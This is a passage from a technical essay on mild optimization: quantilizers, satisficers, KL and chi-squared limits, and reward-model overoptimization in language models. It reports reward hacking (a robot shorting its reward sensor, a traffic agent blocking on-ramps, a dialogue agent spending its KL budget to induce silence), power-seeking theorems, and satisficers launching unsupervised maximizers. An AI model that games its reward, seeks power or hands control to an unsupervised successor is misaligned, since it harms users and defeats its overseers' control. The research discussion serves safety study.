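Suppose the 0.1-quantilizer makes ten choices, each from its own list of 1,000 equally likely actions. Each sequence has a base probability of 10<sup>−30</sup>. The quantilizer gives each sequence it can produce a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup>, so its peak ratio over sequences is ten billion.

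That matters when harm builds up. Suppose each of the 100 most profitable trades in every round adds to the same position in one stock. A single trade does no damage, but ten in a row corner the market. An agent that draws from the base distribution makes ten such trades in a row once in ten billion runs, while the quantilizer does so in every run.

An evaluator who scores the choices one by one gets the usual 4.72 bits each time. Bits add while ratios multiply, so an average per step hides the growth in the peak ratio. Scoring the whole run works better. A typical run of the quantilizer has a total utility of 9.505, which random choice matches about once in 3.7 billion runs, so the run scores 31.8 bits, compared with 99.7 for the maximizer. But the quantilizer's share of the maximizer's score falls from 47 percent for one choice to 32 percent for ten. By that measure the agent seems to grow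 milder with longer runs, even though its peak ratio has risen by a factor of a billion.

### When the limit stays at 1/q

The limit does not compound if the choices are independent and each cost depends on only one choice. The cost of each choice is then at most ten times its base cost, so the total is at most ten times the base total. Taylor's original paper covers this case, a series of separate decisions whose utilities and costs are each summed.

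Independence between steps is essential, even when the whole cost falls on one step. Suppose human traders open a leveraged account 1 percent of the time, and those with an account place a ruinous bet 1 percent of the time. Their base probability of ruin is then 0.01 percent. If both actions look profitable enough to fall in the top tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer opens the account 10 percent of the time and then places the bet 10 percent of the time. Its probability of ruin is 1 percent, a hundred times that of the traders.

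A designer can avoid the compounding by quantilizing once, over complete ten-step plans ranked by total utility. Carey's pinball agent worked roughly this way, because it learned from the best complete games. The table compares the options for ten steps of the thousand-action example.

| Method | Mean utility per step | Peak ratio over sequences | Average number of actions drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
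| Random choice | 0.50 | 1 | 10 |
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.794 | 0.60 | 10 | 13 |
| Quantilize whole plans, q = 0.1 | 0.66 | 10 | 100 |
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 billion | 100 |
| Quantilize whole plans, q = 7 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.95 | 1.4 billion | 14 billion |

Keeping the peak ratio at 10 over the whole run loses most of the benefit, whichever method the designer uses. Choosing whole plans does somewhat better than choosing single steps at the same ratio. But to match the utility of the step-by-step quantilizer, the agent must sample about 1.4 billion plans, and its peak ratio is hardly more reassuring than that quantilizer's. The gap widens with every extra step.

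### Limiting time spent in each state

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy worked out a middle course for Markov decision processes with a finite number of states. She calls the result a quantilal policy. The construction has four steps:

1. Take a reference policy, such as what people do, and work out the share of time it spends in each state. Later steps count for less, by a constant factor per step.
2. Assume that each state carries a hidden penalty, which is never negative. The agent knows only that the penalties average at most 1 under the reference policy.
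3. Multiply the penalties by a constant η, which converts them into units of reward.
4. Choose the policy with the best guaranteed result, meaning its average reward minus η times its average penalty, under the worst penalties that step 2 allows.

The average penalty can be as high as the peak ratio t, as in Carey's worst case for single actions. Here, t is the largest ratio, across all states, of the time the agent spends in a state to the time the reference policy spends there. The agent is therefore guaranteed its average reward minus η × t, so it accepts a higher t only if each extra unit of t adds more than η to its average reward.

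In the leveraged-account example, an agent limited to t = 10 can open the account 10 percent of the time. But ruin has a base probability of 0.01 percent, so the agent can reach it at most 0.1 percent of the time. If it opens the account that often, it can then place the ruinous bet no more often than human traders with open accounts do, because it has already used its full tenfold allowance.

One of Kosoy's posts, *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that a computer can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The method is linear programming. The unknowns are the guaranteed result and the share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action, and the constraints are simple:

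- The shares are not negative and add up to 1.
- The time spent in each state matches the flow into it from the starting point and from other states.
- The agent spends no time in states that the reference policy never visits.
- For every state, the guaranteed result is at most the average reward minus η times the agent's ratio there.

The program maximizes the guaranteed result. Dividing each action's share by the total for its state then gives the policy. Ordinary planning problems of this type can also be solved in polynomial time, so this form of caution is not fundamentally harder to compute. Like an optimal policy, the resulting policy need not depend on history, but it may have to randomize.

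Kosoy's results depend on the assumption that penalties belong to individual states. In the ten-step example, it takes ten trades together to corner the market, so the penalty can be assigned to a state only if that state includes a record of past trades. With that record, there are 10<sup>30</sup> final states, which makes an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states impractical. The planner also requires a known model of how the environment responds to each action. Kosoy left unknown environments for later work.

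### Sampling destinations, not routes

Hidden penalties can also come from a faulty reward signal. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives its maximum reading. They warn against sampling from the highest-scoring policies in such a case. If there are many ways to get into and out of the shower, most of those policies take the robot there, so a policy drawn at random from them probably will too.

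The agent in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" wanders until it has seen every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. The paper calls this agent a quantilizer, but its fixed threshold and uniform choice make it a satisficer over states. Suppose there are 1,000 states with rewards between 0 and 1, and one is corrupt. If good states are plentiful enough that at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ, at least (1 − δ) × 1,000 states meet the threshold. The best guarantee comes from δ ≈ 0.968, which leaves at least 32 states to choose from. In the worst case, one of those has a true reward of 0, and the average true reward is about 0.94.

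The calculation assumes that the agent can reach any state and remain there. For environments where the agent has to keep moving, Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that draws on separate groups of states, each supporting its own high-scoring policy. They describe this version as purely theoretical because the agent must first evaluate every fixed policy. The guarantee weakens when the agent spends much of its time traveling between good states.

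The test of the simple version used a grid of 25 squares. One square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four "goal" squares had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, acted at random 10 percent of the time.

| Agent | 1 goal square | 2 goal squares | 4 goal squares |
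|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Quantilizing helped a great deal with two or more goal squares. With one goal square and δ = 0.8, it averaged only 0.05, while an even choice between the goal and the corrupt square would average 0.45, so the agent almost always settled on the corrupt square. The results also varied widely between runs because each run ends on a single square, good or bad.

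With four goal squares, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and the quantilizer with δ = 0.5 averaged 0.926. Known-utility MEG would therefore give the two almost equal scores for goal-directedness toward the observed reward, although the quantilizer earned over 70 times as much true reward.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

A long run gives an agent time to change the rule by which it chooses. Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer can easily meet its target by turning itself into a maximizer of the same utility function. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so expected utility is at least as high with a maximizer in charge. If a plan would meet the satisficer's target, becoming a maximizer would therefore meet it too, and this is the easier option when the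 plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong concludes that we should treat satisficers as just as dangerous as maximizers, unless someone has programmed very careful rules against such a change. He allows one exception, where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.

Several commenters asked why an agent that already expects to meet its target would change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not. This shows that the agent would accept the change, which is weaker than the title's claim that satisficers want it.

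One commenter gave an example in which the satisficer does need to change. Sally has a target of 9 paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, which she can refuse to get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10 and expect 9, so she can reach her target only by rewriting herself. Armstrong added the example to his post.

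Another reply pointed out that Sally needs this only because she judges each move separately. An agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance would plan to refuse the 9 and could stay as it is. It would act like a maximizer in Sally's game, but when several strategies meet the target, it could still choose among them in its original way. As with quantilizing plans instead of steps, judging whole plans removes a problem that arises when each step is judged separately.

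Commenters also tried to repair the definition by requiring an agent to keep its expected utility above the target forever. Armstrong answered that the agent might then blind itself or switch itself off so that no new information could lower its expectations. Giving it several targets doesn't help in principle, because the smallest of its surpluses over the targets can serve as a single utility. A commenter countered that the more things an agent must do well enough, the harder it becomes to neglect everything else people care about. That seems right, but it depends on how many things are on the list and how well they are chosen.

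In 2017 Armstrong described agents to which his argument doesn't generally apply. They want their expected utility to be close to some value. For example, an agent that wants exactly 9 expected paperclips and can have either 8 or 10 for certain should toss a fair coin to choose between them. No maximizer would prefer the toss to both certain options, whatever its utility function, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs. An agent like this can therefore do worse by its own goal if it becomes a maximizer.

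### Handing the job over

An agent that can't rewrite itself might still build or hire a maximizer. A commenter on Armstrong's post considered this the real problem, because the maximizer might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its target.

If the best of the 1,000 actions is to hand the job to a maximizer, the uniform satisficer and the 0.1-quantilizer each do so 1 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent under the base distribution. A satisficer that picks whichever acceptable option takes the least effort might do so every time.

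The new label changes no utilities or probabilities, so known-utility MEG stays at 2.88 bits and the average outcome score at 4.72. Neither score distinguishes an action that does the job from one that creates something else to do it. After the handover, the successor scores 9.97 bits on both measures, and its peak ratio is 1,000. An evaluator who tested the original agent before the handover would have the wrong score for the successor.

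If the agent makes this choice repeatedly and a handover is permanent, a maximizer eventually takes over.

| Choices made | Chance that a maximizer is in charge | Same chance under the base distribution | Average outcome score of the next choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 4.72 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 5.22 |
| 69 | 50% | 6.7% | 7.34 |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 9.71 |

The last column averages over many copies of the agent. In any one copy, the score jumps from 4.72 to 9.97 without warning.

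Handing over to a successor takes only one choice, so its total probability stays within ten times the base rate. But the harm from that choice includes any harm the successor does afterward.

### Why so many goals call for power

The 1 percent figure assumes that only one of the 100 acceptable actions is dangerous. If most ways to get a good result involve gaining some position of control, a random choice among them will usually involve it too.

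Turner and Tadepalli make this precise in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They start with Pac-Man, who can either die to a ghost or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer survives in four of the six possible orders, because two of the three outcomes require survival. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 is equally likely to choose the outcome worth 10 or the one worth 5. It always survives in the two orders where the ghost is worth 0, and survives half the time in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli write in a caption that two-thirds of the orders strictly favor survival. That is true for the maximizer, but only a third do for this satisficer, though none makes death more likely than survival.

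The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes, A, with a larger one, B, that contains n copies of A. A copy is a part of B that becomes identical to A if we swap the labels of some outcomes. The theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, including:

- maximizers and minimizers,
- softmax policies,
- agents that draw a few options at random and take the best,
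- satisficers that choose uniformly,
- quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

Consider all the possible ways to reassign a utility function's values to the outcomes. For each of these rules and any utility function, the reassignments that make B more likely than A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to 1. In the earlier example where 900 of 1,000 outcomes require control of some resource, n is 9, so at least 90 percent of the reassignments make control at least as likely as its absence.

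In this example, milder choice makes the tendency to seek control more uniform across goals. A maximizer seeks control under 90 percent of the reassignments and avoids it completely under the other 10 percent. The 0.1-quantilizer draws from its top 100 outcomes. Under nearly every reassignment, about 90 of those require control, so it has a roughly 90 percent chance of seeking control.

Having more options isn't enough for the theorem to apply. Suppose an agent can take an apple for certain or choose between two gambles. One gamble gives a 70 percent chance of a cherry and a 30 percent chance of a banana, and the other reverses these odds. If the three fruits have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 in some order, the better gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 when the apple's utility is 0, and at most 7 otherwise. The apple is therefore the best choice in four of the six possible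 orders, even though there are two gambles and only one apple.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem counts the goals produced by reassigning utilities among outcomes. People don't write goals by shuffling utilities at random, so their goals may favor safe outcomes much more or much less often than the count suggests. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. The results also exclude agents whose choices don't respond to the goal in the required way, and Turner and Tadepalli are less worried about agents that respond only in their immediate actions. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room under any of the simple rewards they consider, so the tendency can't appear. They expect it to become stronger as algorithms get better at exploring.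 They also note that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that optimizes that reward, which weakens the link between a theorem about goals and how a trained system behaves.

The philosopher David Thorstad is more skeptical. His paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. The argument for that claim depends on agents with a wide variety of goals seeking enough power to disempower humanity. A theorem that most reassigned goals favor the larger set of outcomes shows much less, since reaching the larger set might require only that the agent stay switched on.

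For quantilizers, the theorem's most important assumption is a uniform base distribution. The theorem doesn't cover a quantilizer built from human behavior, because its choices also depend on how often people choose each option. Such a quantilizer is still at most 1/q times as likely as people are to choose any given plan, which limits the risk from plans people rarely choose.

That protection weakens if the designer discards useless results and samples again. Suppose 98.9 percent of human plans achieve nothing of interest, 1 percent are useful and safe, and 0.1 percent are useful and require control. One in 11 useful plans then requires control, so a 0.1-quantilizer that draws only from useful plans could choose one that requires control up to 91 percent of the time. The base distribution therefore has to be safe among useful plans, which is a much stronger requirement than being safe on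 average.

Neither score would reliably reveal the tendency. An evaluator who suspected it could score the agent for the goal "gain control". In the example with 900 such outcomes out of 1,000, the quantilizer gains control 90 percent of the time, and so does an agent that picks outcomes at random. The quantilizer's MEG for that goal is therefore approximately zero, and its average outcome score is 0.14 bits, the same as the random agent's. If the default distribution were the world without the agent, in which control changes hands one time in a million, its average outcome score would be about 18 bits. The outcome score can therefore reveal the tendency, but only with the right goal and the right default. MEG can't, because its benchmark is random choice, which gains control just as often here.

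### Agents with a target range

The agents Armstrong described in 2017, which aim for a middling value, resemble a design in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024). The user gives the agent an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more measures. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. It isn't told to buy more fruit or to minimize the price.

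With one measure and a single target value, the method works like this:

1. For every state and action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still reach.
2. It picks a candidate action freely, at random or with the help of safety criteria.
3. If the candidate would leave the expected total too low, the agent also picks an action that would leave it too high, or the reverse.
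4. It randomizes between the two so that the average hits the target, giving the candidate as much probability as possible.
5. It passes the target on to the next state at the same relative position in that state's range.

Suppose the target in the thousand-action example is 0.75 and the candidate is worth 0.60. If the agent mixes the candidate with an action worth 0.95, it chooses the candidate with probability 0.2 / 0.35, or about 57 percent. For the fifth step, suppose the next state allows totals from 0 to 6 or from 2 to 10, with equal probability. Before the agent knows which, its range is the average of the two, 1 to 8. If its target is 4.5, halfway along that range, it aims for the halfway point in whichever state it reaches, 3 in the first or 6 in the second, which average 4.5. Because the agent updates its target at every step, it meets the original target over the whole course of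 action, however long.

A satisficer that aims for at least a given amount is a special case at the start, when the upper end of its range is the highest achievable total. The range can shrink as the agent proceeds, and its upper end may fall below the maximum. Dima and colleagues point out that even an agent that starts as a satisficer therefore avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

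The guarantee covers only the measures in the aspiration, so protection from other harms must come from how the agent picks its candidates. One proposed criterion, "disordering potential", measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent tried to make it so. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. A dead end scores zero, a state with four possible endings scores 2 bits, and the start of the ten-step example scores 99.7. An agent that prefers low values avoids positions with many options, which the power-seeking theorems predict agents with most goals will favor. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any criterion completely, since that would be another form of optimization, and suggest a softmax choice that favors low values. They don't test whether the criteria reduce harm. Their method also needs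 a complete model of an environment that never returns to an earlier state.

An agent with an aspiration below the maximum can't always hand the job to a maximizer, because that would overshoot, but it can do so some of the time. With a target of 0.75, it could hand over the job three times in four and take the worst action otherwise. This mixture's known-utility MEG would be only 0.59 bits, far below the quantilizer's 2.88, although the mixture launches a maximizer 75 times as often. Its average outcome score of 7.5 bits would raise some suspicion. Another proposed criterion, KL divergence from a default policy, would count heavily against it. With uniform choice as the default, the mixture's divergence is 9.2 bits, compared with 0.59 for the softmax policy that reaches the same target.

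## Measured mildness in language models

Language models have a base distribution with known probabilities, which the earlier examples had to assume. A base model, trained to predict text and sometimes also to imitate written demonstrations, assigns an exact probability to every possible response. The goal usually comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. This score is the proxy reward, and it serves as the written utility. The true reward is how good the response actually is.

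Developers get higher proxy reward from a base model in two main ways. Reinforcement learning changes the model, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the base model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

### Best-of-n and its distance from the base model

Best-of-n is the weak searcher from the thousand-action example, with a language model supplying the options. It can return a response only if that response is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times the response's base probability. Its peak ratio is therefore at most n, so the guarantee for a quantilizer with q = 1/n also applies to best-of-n. Because best-of-n draws complete responses, the limit applies to the whole response and doesn't compound from word to word.

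Let u be the share of the base model's responses that score lower than the one returned. Under the base model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n its density is n × u<sup>n−1</sup>, which is also the ratio between the two policies. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u), and under best-of-n the average of ln u is −1/n. This gives

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

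For n = 19 the result is 2.944 − 0.947 = 1.997 nats, or 2.88 bits, the weak searcher's figure from the earlier table. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously without ties, and an upper bound under weaker conditions. The formula can be far above the true divergence. If the base model has only two responses, equally likely, the most best-of-n can do is always return the better one, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example with this limit, in which the formula keeps growing with n while the true divergence never exceeds ln 2.

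The chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between the two policies, is their average probability ratio minus 1. The table compares four policies whose average response beats 95 percent of the base model's responses, with values calculated for a smooth range of scores.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared | Peak ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 9.0 | 10 |
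| Top 15 percent, with probability rising in a straight line from the cutoff | 2.09 | 7.9 | 13.3 |
| Best of 19 | 2.00 | 8.8 | 19 |
| Softmax, β = 20 | 2.00 | 9.0 | 20 |

Among all policies with this average, the straight-line policy has the lowest chi-squared, the quantilizer the lowest peak ratio, and the softmax policy the lowest KL divergence. The differences are modest because all four policies spread their probability smoothly.

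With reinforcement learning, a low KL divergence from the base model doesn't ensure a low chi-squared divergence or peak ratio. Suppose a tuned model behaves like its base model 90 percent of the time, and otherwise gives one particular response that the base model gives once in a billion tries. Its KL divergence is only 1.75 nats, less than that of best-of-19 sampling, but its chi-squared divergence is about 10 million and its peak ratio is 100 million.

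### True reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurements of what happens as optimization against a proxy reward increases. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

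With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n,
- d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α measures the early gains and β the damage from over-optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

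KL divergence predicted the harm well within a single method, but it failed as a common scale for reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to gain the same reward and to over-optimize, so it can still be improving at a divergence where best-of-n is already past its peak. Gao and colleagues point out that a change with no bearing on the reward still adds KL divergence, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. They concluded that KL divergence is inadequate for comparing how hard different methods have optimized.

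The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak. Garrabrant's measure, with the base model as the default, would also ignore divergence that doesn't raise the proxy reward. Neither scale shows where the peak lies, and finding it requires measuring the true reward.

In these experiments, a KL penalty let reinforcement learning reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but the gold reward was no better than if training had stopped earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

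The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and found that the curve used for reinforcement learning fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a late stage of training models to reason in which the training reward keeps rising while accuracy on held-out problems collapses.

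How much optimization a reward model can support depends on its data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. The experiments used 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons, the gain in true reward grew roughly as the square root of ln M or of the KL limit, whichever was smaller. This law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation, both for best-of-n and for a policy that reweights responses by their scores.

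According to the theory behind the law, if there are M comparisons and a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, divergence beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats cannot raise the theoretical ceiling on the gain. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, that is 6.4 nats, about the divergence of best-of-1,600. Ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats. Gillen proposed deriving the permitted optimization from the measured reliability of the goal, and this formula is a rough way to do so for language models. But the theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, and it concerns the average response, so it doesn't limit the harm from a rare one.

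### Small divergences that allow large changes

A limit on KL divergence from the base model can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Some policies then have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence, but no more true reward than the base model.

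Suppose one response in 100 million earns a mistaken reward of 10,000. A tuned model that gives this response one time in 1,000 raises its average proxy reward by 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. If the mistaken reward is 1 million and one response in a trillion earns it, the model needs to give that response only one time in 100,000 for the same gain. The KL divergence then falls below 0.0002 nats, while the peak ratio rises from 100,000 to 10 million. The peak ratio therefore still reveals the problem when the KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

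Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that samples from the base distribution but accepts only responses above a reward threshold, which they note could model a satisficer. If the errors are independent of the true reward and heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the base model's, so the satisficer ends up no better than imitation, but no worse. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed, the average true reward grows without limit instead. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of the true reward in practice.

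"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested reward models by scoring 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B, then searching for inputs that would get extreme scores. The reward models looked light-tailed. The best input found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The paper warns that future reward models could have heavier tails.

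A KL limit has a different weakness when the base model is only a prediction of what trusted people would do, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows. In a situation it has never seen, an ideal predictor gives meaningful probability to people switching to some simple new behavior, because it can't rule that out. A reinforcement learning agent can wait for such a situation and then switch, which adds to its KL divergence from the base model only once. Cohen and colleagues prove that the amount added depends roughly on how many bits it takes to describe the situation and the goal. If the description takes 20 bits, the switch adds about 14 nats, even if the people in question would never behave that way. More training data raises this amount extremely slowly, because simple situations that have never occurred before keep turning up.

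In their experiment, the language model Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent controlled the teacher and got more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Its total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or word fragments). An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agent learned to say nothing, and the student often said nothing either.

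The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns to start this pattern, and continuing it used almost none. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts from the agents and the base model, it preferred the 10-nat agent's only 15 percent of the time and the 20-nat agent's 11 percent. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because the agent had not learned to get much reward, so these figures describe agents that optimized successfully.

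The total KL divergence, not the average per token, predicted the change. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often and the 20-nat agent more often, although the divergence per token was lower. Ten nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, but it is also the divergence of choosing the best of 60,000 complete conversations. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that its base model does once in 22,000 conversations. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 over complete conversations would do it at most once in 2,200.

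Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor. It gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible model of the trusted people assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this predictor is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues could not test the predictor because they have no practical way to build it from a language model.

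### Averaging the ratio and not its logarithm

Because chi-squared averages the ratio itself, an action that has become a million times more likely counts for a great deal even if the agent takes it rarely. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the base policy. Measured in standard deviations, a policy's gain in true reward is then at least

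(1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)].

In the thousand-action example with r = 0.9, the 0.1-quantilizer gains 1.56 standard deviations of proxy reward with a chi-squared divergence of 9, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.28 standard deviations of true reward. Best-of-19 has a similar guarantee of 0.30. The erratic maximizer has the same MEG, but its chi-squared divergence is 811, and under the formula it could lose 12 standard deviations of true reward. The quantilizer's guarantee is above zero only if the correlation r exceeds about 0.85.

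Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on flawed rewards in five settings. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and an unconstrained agent learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could go faster. They then tried several penalties on each agent's distance from a base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands. Higher is better.

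| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −12.3 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
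| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

A limit on actions compares the agent with the base policy one decision at a time, while a limit on states and actions also covers the situations the agent brings about. This difference mattered most for insulin, where giving slightly less at each step looks harmless but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Like a limit on states and actions, Kosoy's quantilal policies limit the time an agent spends in each state.

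The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less. For the language model, chi-squared gave a true reward 0.13 higher than KL did, which is less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. Both distances kept the true reward above the base model's, and removing the limit nearly halved the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer could find only by measuring true reward. They expect the distinction between actions and states to matter for language models too, once the models act over many turns.

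Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why a large n is risky even when the reward model is accurate on average. Suppose one response in 100 has a score that is 0.5 too high and the reward model is right about all the others. The typical (root-mean-square) error over the base model's responses is only 0.05. Best-of-100 has a 63 percent chance of drawing the overrated response at least once, and it returns that response if its score is the highest. In general, an error of ε on the base distribution can cause a loss of about ε × √n.

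Their remedy is the straight-line policy from the earlier table. The sampler estimates a cutoff from a batch of responses, then draws again and accepts a response with a probability that rises linearly with its score above the cutoff, whereas a quantilizer accepts all responses above the cutoff with equal probability. Best-of-n uses n both to find good responses and to set how hard to optimize. The new sampler uses a separate setting for how hard to optimize, so extra draws only help it find an acceptable response.

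Huang and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. As n grew, best-of-n's proxy reward kept rising, but its accuracy improved and then fell. The new sampler's proxy reward stopped rising and its accuracy held up. They also prove that the average ratio of an ideal policy to the base model, which is chi-squared plus 1, governs the best result any method can guarantee. If that policy also has a low peak ratio, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible. Otherwise, as the reward model's error ε falls, the loss from best-of-n can shrink more slowly, in proportion to ε<sup>2/3</sup> instead of ε.

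Later work mostly agrees. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) argues that a KL penalty alone does not make training robust enough, and cites evidence that mixing KL with chi-squared divergence reduces over-optimization. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses Rényi divergences, a family that runs from KL divergence to the logarithm of the peak ratio. It proves that a fixed limit on a divergence above KL in this family keeps the proxy reward bounded, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

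### Milder sampling at a fixed distance

Developers can also soften the choice among the n draws. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues test two such methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Soft best-of-n picks among the draws with a softmax rule, so it ranges from a random pick to ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of responses and keeps the best. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the softmax policy with the same average proxy reward, and it has only one parameter to set.

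For their first test, they drew 60,000 responses to one prompt from Pythia, a small open language model, and made the proxy wrong only for the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. With the top 5 percent affected, a well-tuned soft best-of-n got about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward. Ordinary best-of-n did worse because best-of-50 picks a response from the top 5 percent 92 percent of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer would do so half the time.

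They also trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences labeled by a larger reward model, sometimes with 25 percent label noise. When over-optimization appeared, soft best-of-n with a tuned setting held the true reward at its peak. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to pick a response at random, which is imitation. Milder sampling therefore kept the true reward up, but the safe amount of optimization varied between proxies, and no single KL divergence marked the limit. Their tuning method also needs true-reward scores for a sample of responses.

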